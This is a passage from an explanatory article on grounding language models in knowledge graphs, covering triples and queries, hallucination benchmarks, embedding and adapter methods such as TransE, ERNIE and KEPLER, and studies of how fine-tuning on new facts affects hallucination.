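# Knowledge graphs as grounding for language models: trained-in facts, looked-up facts and the limits of both

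## What is a knowledge graph, and how could it ground a language model?

A knowledge graph stores facts about things and the named relations between them in a form that a program can query. The Austrian linguist Edgar Schneider coined the term in 1972, and it came into common use after 2012, when Google began using a product of that name in its search engine. Companies now use knowledge graphs for facts about their products and customers, biologists use them for genes and proteins, and volunteers maintain Wikidata, a free general-purpose graph that anyone can edit.

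A language model holds facts quite differently from a knowledge graph. It is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next, and any facts it picked up are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a person's birthplace directly in the weights. The practical way to get the fact is to ask the model, which usually answers fluently whether or not it learned the fact. Grounding a model in a knowledge graph means making its answers depend on the facts in the graph, in the hope that it will make up fewer answers.

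### Triples, schemas and queries

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: a subject, a relation and an object. The subject is an entity, such as a person or a city, and the object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date. Five triples are enough to describe part of a small family:

- (Ana, brother, Boris)
- (Ana, parent, Dora)
- (Dora, child, Boris)
- (Boris, born in, Ghent)
- (Ghent, country, Belgium)

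A knowledge graph might record that Ana has a brother, Boris, and a parent, Dora, and that Boris comes from Ghent. It is called a graph because it can be drawn with entities as dots and relations as labelled arrows between them. Wikidata gives every entity and relation a code, so the triple (Ghent, country, Belgium) becomes (Q1296, P17, Q31). The codes distinguish the Belgian city from the Ghents in Kentucky and New York.

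Freebase, a similar graph that opened in 2007, no longer runs. Google bought it, announced its closure in 2014, and helped move some of the content to Wikidata. It still matters because researchers wrote several standard sets of test questions based on Freebase, and many experiments use frozen copies of it.

A schema sets out the types and relations that a graph may use, and any rules on them. For the family above, it might require "born in" to link a person to a city and limit each person to one birthplace. A formal schema, or ontology, can also allow new facts to be inferred. The five triples do not include (Dora, child, Ana), but if the ontology declares "child" to be the reverse of "parent", a program called a reasoner can derive it from (Ana, parent, Dora). Without that declaration, a search for Dora's children returns only Boris.

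A graph query is a pattern with blanks in it. Take the question "In which country was Ana's brother born?" As a query it becomes three patterns that share their blanks:

- (Ana, brother, ?x)
- (?x, born in, ?y)
- (?y, country, ?z)

The query engine searches for a set of values that turns all three patterns into stored triples. The first pattern gives Boris for ?x, the second then gives Ghent for ?y, and the third gives Belgium for ?z. This is called a multi-hop question because answering it requires two or more linked triples. The same query on the same graph returns the same result every time. It returns a wrong result if one of the triples is wrong, and nothing if one is missing.

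The family graph also connects Ana to Boris through their parent Dora. This route shows that Boris is Ana's sibling or half-sibling, but only the first triple shows that he is her brother, because the graph does not record anyone's sex.

### What an empty result means

Suppose someone queries the family graph for (Ana, sister, ?x) and gets no results. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the graph is false, so Ana has no sister. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so Ana may have sisters whom nobody entered.

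Which assumption is right depends on how people fill the graph. An airline can treat its booking records as closed because a passenger who is not in them has no seat. Wikidata's editors have not entered everyone's sister, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a person has none. Editors can mark a relation as having no value, which separates a known absence from a gap, but they have not done so for most entities and relations. The query engine returns the same empty result under either assumption. The system's designer can specify how to interpret that result, but otherwise the interpretation is left to the language model. A model that receives an empty result and writes "Ana has no sister" has treated the graph as closed without being told to.

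### False and unsupported

A language model's made-up content is usually called hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their research survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition covers two faults that require different checks. We check a statement's accuracy against the world and its support against the evidence the model had.

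Alansari and Luqman illustrate the difference with a user who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. If the model names Charles Dickens, it contradicts its source, which they call an intrinsic hallucination. If it names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date the source doesn't give, that is an extrinsic hallucination. They note that extrinsic hallucinations are often accurate. They also describe a later division into factuality and faithfulness errors. This nearly matches the division between false and unsupported claims, but faithfulness errors also include ignoring an instruction and making mistakes in logic, such as answering 50 to "5+5x5", which a store of facts would do little to prevent.

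For the first fault, false statements, there are recent figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall from an independent benchmarking firm. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and models answer without tools. It therefore tests parametric memory, meaning what a model can recall from its weights alone. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and the firm then computes a "hallucination rate":

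incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

It measures how often a model that did not get a question right gave a wrong answer when it could have responded "I don't know".

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also at their highest effort setting, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

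These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it answered fewer than 5% of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which the firm calculates as the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Together with its rate of 50%, that implies it got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

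More accurate models do not seem to guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, but still guessed on most of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, and it guessed more often. The guessing rate can also fall a lot without any outside source of facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with the arrival of GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier version of the test whose scores are not directly comparable. A model that declines to answer more often is therefore an alternative to a knowledge graph for reducing guessing.

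### Correct, reached and supported

When a model can draw on a graph, it helps to distinguish three properties of an answer rather than ask only whether the model hallucinated. An answer is correct if it is true of the world, reached if it appears in what the graph returned, and supported if it follows from the triples the system retrieved, whether or not those triples are true.

The question about Ana's brother shows how these can differ. In the table, "brother", "born in" and "country" stand for the three triples in the query above.

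| Triples retrieved | True birthplace of Boris | Model's answer | Correct | Reached | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brother, born in, country | Ghent | Belgium | yes | yes | yes |
| brother, born in | Ghent | Belgium | yes | no | no |
| brother, country | Ghent | Belgium | yes | yes | no |
| brother, born in, country | Lille | Belgium | no | yes | yes |
| brother, born in, country | Lille | France | yes | no | no |

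In the second row, the model has supplied the last step, that Ghent is in Belgium, from parametric memory. Most people would accept that, but they might object if the graph described a company's suppliers and the model filled in the last step about one of them. The problem in the third row is harder to catch. "Belgium" appears in the retrieved material, so a check that only looks for the answer there would pass it, but nothing retrieved connects Boris with Ghent. The model may have picked the only country mentioned in that material.

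The last two rows assume that the graph is wrong about Boris. A model that follows the graph then gives a false answer that the graph fully supports. A model that ignores the graph and answers "France" is right, but by Alansari and Luqman's definition it has also committed an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicted its source. A graph can directly provide support for an answer, but that support makes the answer correct only to the extent that the triples are true and the query captures what the question means.

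### Training the facts in, or looking them up

Implicit integration trains the graph's facts into the model's weights. In the simplest version, a developer turns triples into sentences, such as "Boris was born in Ghent", and trains the model on them. Other versions change the training objective or add modules to the network. When a user later asks about Ana's brother, the model answers from parametric memory without consulting the graph. If the training worked, that memory includes the facts about Boris. Because the system retrieves no triples, none can support the answer in the sense above, but one can still check whether the answer is correct or agrees with the training graph.

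Explicit integration keeps the facts in the graph and gives the model access to them while it answers. A typical system recognises "Ana" in the question, finds her in the graph, and collects a subgraph, the small part of the graph that seems relevant. It then adds the subgraph's triples to the model's prompt along with the question. This is KG-RAG, retrieval-augmented generation that retrieves triples, paths or subgraphs instead of passages of text. In another version, the model acts as a graph agent and queries the graph over several turns, first finding Boris and then looking up where he was born. Both versions record what the system retrieved, so someone can check whether it supports the answer. An editor can also correct Boris's birthplace in the graph, which changes the evidence for the next answer without retraining the model.

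Surveys divide the field in other ways. *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods into learning, inference and validation, which roughly means before, during and after generation. In validation, a system checks the model's output against the graph, which neither implicit nor explicit integration quite describes. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into five groups. In the first three, facts enter at different stages of training: before it, through altered training text; during it, through a changed architecture or objective; or after it, through fine-tuning and small add-on modules. The other two are retrieval at answer time and correction of finished output.

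The closest match to implicit and explicit is the division between parametric and non-parametric methods in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models* (Yadav, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 184 papers. The match is not exact, because the non-parametric group includes constrained decoding, in which a schema can limit what the model writes next and which need not involve looking up any fact. Wang and colleagues classify the model KnowBert under "during training" because its developers built a special layer into the network, although they describe the layer as one that consults a graph in real time. KnowBert would count as explicit if methods were sorted by where the fact is when the model answers.

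### How researchers score the answers

Most experiments on question answering over graphs report Hit@1, F1 or both. Hit@1 is the share of questions for which the system's first answer is among the reference answers. Scoring is often looser when a language model writes free text, and some researchers count a hit whenever a reference answer appears anywhere in the output.

F1 suits questions with several answers. Precision, P, is the share of the system's answers that are in the reference set, and recall, R, is the share of the reference set that the system gave. Then

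F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

which researchers usually average over all questions. A system that lists every country in Europe has perfect recall for Ana's brother and a dreadful F1.

Both measures depend on the reference answers, which often come from the graph itself. For example, a model might answer "Who are Dora's children?" with "Ana and Boris", which is true, when the stored triples give only Boris. Precision is then 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. Hit@1 is zero because the model put Ana first. The scoring treats a fact missing from the graph as false, so it marks down a correct answer. Neither measure tests whether an answer is supported, so the first three rows of the table would all get full marks on the question about Ana's brother.

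Comparing scores between papers is risky. Yadav and colleagues found that differences in tasks, datasets and domains made it difficult to rank methods together, and Hit@1 scores also depend heavily on the language model used.

Evidence coverage is the share of the triples needed for an answer that a system retrieves, whatever answer it then gives. A system that finds (Ana, brother, Boris) and (Boris, born in, Ghent) but misses (Ghent, country, Belgium) has a coverage of two thirds. Someone has to decide which triples are needed, and graphs often hold more than one route to an answer. If the direct route is the standard, a system that went through Dora would also score two thirds, even though it reached the same country, because it missed the triple that names Boris as Ana's brother. Full coverage makes a supported answer possible, but the model may still misinterpret the triples or answer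 from its trained-in facts instead.

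## How are graph facts trained into a model?

To train a language model, a developer gives it text with a piece missing and has it predict that piece. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction was from the right text, and a program changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The developer can add graph facts through the text, the loss or a few extra weights. The developer can also keep the graph outside the language model as lists of numbers and train the model to use them, which is only partly implicit integration.

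Most of the early experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models such as BERT, which fill in blanks and label text but do not write answers. Chatbots use decoder models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The decoder methods described below date from 2024 and 2025. The older work is still relevant mainly because the newer methods reuse parts of it.

### Rewriting triples as sentences

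Training on sentences made from triples requires no change to the model or the loss, but the triples must first be turned into sentences. This would be quick for the family graph. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (Agarwal, Ge and colleagues, 2020) does it for the whole of English Wikidata, about 45 million triples with some 1,500 relations, to produce the KELM corpus.

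To learn to write sentences from triples, the model needed examples of triples paired with sentences, and the sentences came from Wikipedia. For each entity, a program searched the opening section of its article for sentences that mentioned the object of one of its triples. If a sentence there in an article about Boris mentioned Ghent, the program would pair it with (Boris, born in, Ghent). It did not check that the sentence was about his birth, because there are too many ways to express a relation. The program found sentences for about 35% of the triples and for fewer than half of the relations.

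The researchers then trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, on these pairs. T5 picked up Wikipedia's conventions, such as opening articles about people with their dates and occupation, so it made up an occupation when the input contained none. Given only the dates of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan professional wrestler, it described him as "an Albanian actor". A shorter round of training on a small dataset, in which the sentences matched their triples exactly, reduced these made-up details.

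To produce the corpus, a program grouped triples with the same subject into sets of up to five, and the trained model wrote a sentence for each set. A separate scoring model then removed the worst 1%, leaving about 18 million sentences. Human raters checked the output for 200 sets and gave it an average of 4.36 out of 5 for meaning, where 5 meant the text was complete, with nothing invented. That is a good score, but some invented details probably remain in a corpus of this size, and they can be hard to spot. For example, Ana's two triples might become "Ana is the daughter of Dora and the sister of Boris", which is natural English, although the graph does not record that Ana is female.

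The rewriting also loses information. The exact relation name can disappear, as when "inception" becomes "founded". Each sentence also covers only one entity's direct relations, so the family corpus would contain Boris's birthplace and Ghent's country but no sentence connecting Ana with Belgium.

Agarwal and colleagues added these sentences to the documents that REALM, a retrieval-based model, looks up while it answers, so they did not test what a model remembers from the sentences alone. In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested this without lookup. They trained some copies of T5 on KELM sentences and others on the raw triples, in both cases mixed half and half with ordinary web text to preserve the model's language ability. They hid either the subject or the object during training, never the relation. For instance, given "Pulp Fiction, award received" and a blank, T5 had to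 produce "Palme d'Or".

The raw triples worked about as well as the sentences. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions matched to Freebase triples, the largest T5, with 11 billion weights, scored 47.3% after training on triples, 45.9% after training on sentences and 45.0% with neither. The elaborate rewriting of triples as sentences therefore seems to have been unnecessary for T5. Developers still use a simpler version with newer models. *Graph Machine Learning in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes a method in which ChatGPT turns (China, capital, Beijing) into "China's capital is Beijing", and an open model trains on such sentences.

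Training on separate triples does not seem to teach a model how to combine them. Moiseev and colleagues also trained an 800-million-weight T5 on a graph of about 135,000 facts about films, for roughly 380 passes. Its score rose from 24.5% to 71.5% on questions that needed one triple, but only from 32.7% to 33.6% on questions that needed two. In the family graph, such a model might well correctly answer that Boris was born in Ghent and that Ghent is in Belgium, but still fail to name the country where Ana's brother was born.

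Whether the training text consists of triples or sentences, the facts are spread across the model's weights, with no record of which triple each one came from. If an editor corrects a person's birthplace in the graph, the model's answer stays the same until the developer retrains the model or edits its weights.

### Turning the graph into vectors

Several other methods start from graph embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for an entity or a relation, and a program chooses the numbers so that simple arithmetic on them roughly reproduces the graph. The best-known recipe is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, published in 2013. If h is the vector of a triple's subject (its "head"), r that of the relation and t that of the object (its "tail"), then h + r should land close to t. The score of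 a triple is the distance by which it misses:

d = ‖h + r − t‖

A low score is good. Take the triple (Dora, child, Boris), with two numbers per vector:

- Dora = (0.6, 0.8)
- child = (0.1, −1.4)
- Boris = (0.8, −0.6)

Adding the first two vectors gives (0.7, −0.6). One way to measure the distance d from this sum to Boris's vector is to add up the gaps in each coordinate. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so d = 0.1. Real embeddings are longer. Bordes and colleagues used 20 or 50 numbers per vector, and later systems have used up to about a thousand.

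The vectors start out random. For each triple in the graph, the training program makes a corrupted copy by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity, and then computes

loss = max(0, γ + d(true triple) − d(corrupted triple)),

where γ is a margin that the developer sets, here 1. Suppose the random entity is Ghent, with the vector (−1, 0). The corrupted triple (Dora, child, Ghent) has a distance of 2.3, so the loss is max(0, 1 + 0.1 − 2.3) = 0 and nothing changes. Now suppose it is Ana, with the vector (0.6, −0.8). The distance is only 0.3 and the loss is 0.8, so the program moves the vectors to push Ana further away from Dora + child.

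But (Ana, parent, Dora) implies that Ana is Dora's child. Training that counts (Dora, child, Ana) as false applies the closed-world assumption to a graph that may be far from complete.

Adding the missing triple would require Dora + child to land on both Ana and Boris, which would pull their vectors together. The vector for "brother", which leads from Ana to Boris, would then shrink towards zero. Bordes and colleagues present this as an advantage for sibling relations, which hold in both directions. It is a drawback for "brother", because a vector close to zero leads just as well from Boris to Ana, implying that Ana is Boris's brother. Bordes and colleagues also found that TransE was not competitive with the best methods on a small kinship dataset.

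Subjects with many objects are a more general weakness. TransE was tested on completing triples it had not trained on, using a Freebase sample with about 15,000 entities. It ranked the right object in its top ten 66.7% of the time for relations like "born in", where many subjects share one object, but only 19.7% of the time for relations like "child", where one subject has many objects.

TransE compressed that sample's 483,142 training triples into about 810,000 numbers and lost much of the detail. Even for triples drawn from its own training data, it placed the right entity in the top ten only 42.7% of the time. Unlike a graph query, it also returns a ranking of all the entities. For the birthplace of the rapper Lil Wayne, the ranking began with New Orleans, Atlanta and Austin. Every entity gets a score, so the result is never empty, and a good score does not show that the triple was in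 the graph.

### Changing what the model has to predict

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, built TransE vectors into BERT. They pointed out that a model reading "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind" cannot tell whether Dylan is a songwriter or an author unless it has information about the title. ERNIE starts with an entity linker, a program that matches names in the text to entities in Wikidata. It then fetches a 100-number TransE vector for each one. The first six layers of the network process the words alone. In each of the next six, a word's vector and its entity's vector meet:

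combined = f(W₁ × word + W₂ × entity + b)

Here W₁, W₂ and b are weights learned in training, and f is a fixed function. The layer uses the result to update both vectors. Training does not change the initial TransE vectors.

The new part of the loss trains the model to link words to entities. The training program hides 15% of the links and replaces another 5% with wrong ones, and the model has to choose the right entity from those in the text. In "Boris left Ghent to visit Ana", it would have to match "Boris" to the entity Boris rather than to Ghent or Ana. The total loss adds this part to BERT's two original losses, for predicting hidden words and for judging whether one sentence follows another.

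The new loss doesn't require the model to predict where Boris was born. The graph's relations enter only through the TransE vectors, so the trained weights mostly hold a way of using those vectors. ERNIE also needs the linker and the vector table every time it runs. Like KnowBert, it still looks up vectors, although surveys generally classify it as a training method, as Wang, Hu and colleagues do.

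KEPLER removed the lookup. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, objected that a linker's mistakes carry over into the model, that separately trained vectors fit poorly with the model's own, and that both slow it down. Their method keeps no table of entity vectors. Instead, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, processes a short description of each entity from Wikipedia, and its output serves as the entity's vector. Training then changes RoBERTa's weights until these outputs behave as TransE vectors should. The loss is a sum of two parts:

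L = L(graph) + L(words)

With one corrupted triple for each true one, the graph part is

L(graph) = −log σ(γ − d(true triple)) − log σ(d(corrupted triple) − γ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the family vectors above and γ = 1, this comes to about 0.58 when the corrupted triple contains Ghent and 1.44 when it contains Ana. As before, the larger loss pushes Ana away. The other part, L(words), is the ordinary masked-word loss: the training program selects 15% of the tokens in normal text, hides most of them, and the model has to predict the originals.

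The masked-word loss is essential, evidently because training on the graph loss alone damages the model's ability to process language. On TACRED, a test of naming the relation between two entities in a sentence, RoBERTa had an F1 of 70.2 after extra training on ordinary text. Training on the graph loss alone reduced this to 62.0, while training on both losses together raised it to 72.0.

After training, the developer can throw away the graph and the relation vectors, leaving a RoBERTa of the same size and speed with different weights. This makes KEPLER a much clearer case of implicit integration than ERNIE, but nobody can trace anything in those weights back to a triple. KEPLER can handle a new entity without retraining, since it needs only a description to compute a vector. A changed fact is harder to handle because the weights still carry whatever the old triple contributed, even if the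 developer edits Boris's description.

### Training a small module and freezing the rest

When training changes all of a model's weights, new material can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Knowledge Fusion via Bidirectional Information Aggregation* (2025) calls it inevitable whenever a method modifies the weights. KEPLER's results suggest it can be avoided, at least for a small model and a well-mixed training set. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, KEPLER scored 87.2%, against 87.1% for the RoBERTa model trained only on ordinary text. Forgetting is still a risk, though, and retraining a large model is expensive. Both are reasons to freeze the original weights and train a small added module, often called an adapter.

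In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) froze a RoBERTa model with 355 million weights and attached an adapter with 42 million. The adapter processes the output of three of RoBERTa's layers and adds its own output to RoBERTa's. They trained it on 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had already matched to Wikidata triples. For each sentence, the adapter had to identify which of 430 relations held between two marked entities. For "Boris grew up in Ghent, where he was born", with both names marked, the correct label would be "born in".

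This task supplies both entities, so the adapter never has to produce "Ghent". It probably learns more about how sentences express "born in" than about who was born where. The trained adapter still raised F1 from 76.2 to 77.5 on a test of assigning types to entities, while an untrained adapter of the same size made no difference. The researchers also trained a separate adapter on grammar. Because the two share no weights, training one cannot overwrite the other. Correcting a single fact still means retraining the adapter that contains it.

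For decoder models, the usual way to reduce the computing resources needed for training is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A weight matrix W in a mid-sized model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, so that the model uses W + BA instead of W. A and B together have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. The training text can be the same sentences or triples as before. LoRA therefore changes where the facts are stored and how much computing the training needs, but it provides no better record of where the facts came from. A developer can restore the original model by removing BA, but cannot remove a single triple separately from the rest.

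*InfuserKI* (2024) argues that training on an entire graph also wastes effort on facts the model already knows and can make the model forget some of them. Its method separates the facts the model knows from those it doesn't and uses adapters to add the new ones. According to *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (2025), a newer method called KEFF puts a filter in front of the model for a similar purpose.

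Tian et al. (2024) designed KG-Adapter for decoder models, and despite its name it works differently from K-Adapter. Its added layers take in graph data, organised both by entity and by relation, and combine it with the text as the model writes its answer. The researchers trained 28 million weights for a model with 7 billion. The trained weights mainly need to store how to read a graph, since the facts can come with the question.

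### Feeding graph vectors to a decoder

Nishat, Coletta and colleagues introduced ALIGNed-LLM in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (July 2025). In this system, a decoder model receives an entity's TransE vector as part of its input. They borrowed the idea from LLaVA, which lets a language model process pictures by converting them into vectors of the kind it uses for words.

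The system works as follows. A program trains TransE on the graph and saves the entity vectors in a table, which then stays fixed. Each question comes with the name of one entity that it is about, so the system does not have to find the entity itself. It takes that entity's vector from the table and passes it through a projection layer, a small network that converts it to the length and format of the language model's word vectors. In the simplest version this is a single formula:

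converted vector = W × entity vector + b

The system joins the converted vector to the vectors of the question's words, and the model generates its answer from the combined input. Training has two stages. In the first, the projection layer learns to convert the vectors while the language model stays frozen. In the second, the projection layer and the language model's output layer train together on questions and answers.

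Nishat and colleagues mainly wanted to stop models from confusing entities with similar names. They worked with company ownership records from a large European central bank. In their example, a model trained on the graph as text confused BetaCorp with its subsidiary, Beta Corp Spa. The two names share most of their tokens, but each company has its own vector.

ALIGNed-LLM raised the share of exact answers on the ownership questions from 76.6% to 90.1% for TinyLlama-1.1B and from 64.8% to 71.3% for Vicuna-13B, both small open models, compared with training the same models on the same questions and answers as plain text. On questions from Wikidata, Vicuna rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%, while Mistral-7B rose from 22.1% to 60.5%. The Mistral result deserves some suspicion because, with plain text training, Mistral did far worse than TinyLlama, a much smaller model, so that training may simply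 have gone badly.

This design combines explicit and implicit integration. It is explicit in that the system, when it answers, looks up an identifiable entity's entry in a store outside the language model. But it retrieves no triples that could support an answer. Dora's vector reflects (Dora, child, Boris) along with everything else the graph holds about her, and nobody can read the separate facts back out of it. The table also leaves out the relation vectors, so "child" reaches the language model only as a word in the question. The design is implicit in that turning Dora's vector into the answer "Boris" depends on weights adjusted in training.

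For a question with several steps, such as "In which country was Ana's brother born?", the system would receive only Ana's vector. The facts about Boris and Ghent could affect the answer only if they had left some trace in that vector or if the language model had them in its parametric memory.

Nishat and colleagues write that an update requires only new embeddings. This may be true in a narrow sense, but none of their four sets of questions tests a changed fact. If a developer corrects one triple and retrains TransE from scratch, the new vectors could reproduce the graph equally well but be laid out differently. For instance, swapping the two coordinates of every vector in the family example would leave all the distances unchanged. But the projection layer was trained on the old layout, so it would map every entity incorrectly. To avoid this, the developer would have to adjust the existing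 vectors gradually or retrain the projection layer too.

Other recent systems lie at different points between the two routes. *KnowLA* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) inserts entity vectors through an added layer and trains that layer together with LoRA. *KnowLA* reports that this helps activate facts the language model already holds in its weights. If so, the vectors act partly as cues for stored facts and not only as a source of new ones. *Knowledge Fusion via Bidirectional Information Aggregation* describes a method closer to the explicit end. It leaves the weights unchanged and brings in graph knowledge while the model answers, using attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the different parts of its input.

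Whether a method changes the model's weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate where the facts are stored. GAIL, another method that *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* covers, fine-tunes a language model on pairs of questions and graph queries. This changes the weights, but the training is meant to teach the model how to write queries, and the facts stay in the graph.

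## Does training on graph facts reduce hallucination?

A model that holds the facts in its weights doesn't have to find the right entity and triples in a graph, so it avoids retrieval errors and the user doesn't wait for a lookup. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that parametric knowledge remains essential for fluency, speed and integration across contexts, even though many models can use search tools. A long answer may draw on hundreds of small facts, and looking up each one would be slow.

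The evidence that a model can freely combine trained-in facts is weaker. Moiseev and colleagues' T5 hardly improved on questions that needed two triples. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A model that could give everyone's month of birth still couldn't learn to tell whether the month was even-numbered unless it wrote out the month first. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should help but uses up some of the time saved by skipping the lookup.

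### Models trained on nothing but a graph

It is usually hard to tell why a model got a fact wrong. The fact may have been missing from its training text, the text may have contained an error, or the model may have failed to learn it. Hron, Culp and colleagues avoided this problem in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) by training models from scratch only on triples from Google's knowledge graph. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights. They tested the models by giving them a subject and a relation and letting them complete the object.

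An answer counted as a hallucination if the graph did not list it as an object for the given subject and relation, so a true answer missing from the graph would also count.

The smallest training set had about 6.5 million triples, 1% of the graph, and the largest model still hallucinated on about 5% of those facts after the longest training. Larger models hallucinated less, and every model needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to its lowest rate. At the time, developers usually trained on text for only one pass or a few. With ten times as many triples, a model of the same size hallucinated more after the same number of passes. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times larger than the standard guideline recommended for the amount of data.

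Every model hallucinated at least half the time on facts outside the training set. A model cannot infer many of these facts, such as the track names on an album, from other facts. Long training eventually raised the hallucination rate on unseen facts while lowering it on trained ones.

Hron and colleagues also reduced hallucination by making the output less random. This cut the rate on trained facts from about 5% to 1.5%, but when there were several correct objects, the models gave fewer of them. A model trained on a larger family might name Boris every time and never mention his siblings. Hron and colleagues point out that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

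Today's models probably need repetition too, but the exact percentages probably don't apply to them, since they are far larger and learn from text that repeats well-known facts many times. Wording also seems to matter. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a companion experiment in which models first learned the invented biographies and then practised answering questions about half of the people. The models correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half when each person had one biography, but 96.6% when each had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. A program that uses a single template to turn triples into sentences would give the model only one wording of each fact.

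### What new facts do to old ones

Developers normally add graph facts to a model that has already learned a great deal from text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how adding new facts affects what the model already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions made from Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they tried each question 170 times with different examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions.

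They then fine-tuned (further trained) copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. None of the test questions were in these sets, so the copies had to answer them from what they had learned earlier. Wrong answers were the measure of hallucination.

The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Unknown facts did little harm at first, when the copies had learned few of them, but accuracy fell as they learned the rest. With a half-and-half set, it was 43.0% at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes, and 38.8% after 50. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

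accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the copy answers correctly after fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in U.

A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts suffered much greater damage. On test questions that the original model had consistently got right, the copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its best point to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on relations that were not in the fine-tuning set, so learning where places are could make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

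Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three small open models, two versions of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest Qwen's accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that also found the effect in long-form writing and in general instruction data. The effect therefore looks real, although neither Gekhman's nor Kaplan's group tested a model close in size to today's flagships.

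Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that it teaches a model a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues think the main cause is interference between similar entities. To test this, they taught Qwen which countries made-up places belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If a guessing habit were the cause, both kinds of name should do equal harm. But accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points after training on a million facts about the name-like places, and by at most 4 after training on a million about the coded ones.

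Their explanation is that new facts go into the same store as old ones. Learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer to an old question by roughly

change = learning rate × answer effect × overlap,

where the overlap measures how similar the model's internal vectors for the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. Guessing may still contribute, since the two explanations are compatible.

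If interference is the main cause, it is a problem for training on graphs, because most of their entities have ordinary names that resemble other names. In the central bank example from Nishat and colleagues, the model confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa and then named the wrong company as the one controlling a bank. Training on Wikidata's codes instead of names might avoid the interference, but users ask about Ghent by name rather than by its code, Q1296.

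### Remedies, and what the model already holds

Gekhman and colleagues tried stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, and replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". With the half-and-half set, the model trained on "I don't know" answers responded to 58.7% of test questions at its best point and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Kaplan and colleagues froze everything except the model's attention layers. This kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

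These remedies work by keeping new facts out, which is no use to a developer who wants to put a graph in. Self-distillation is more promising. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy's predictions:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference from the frozen copy's predictions

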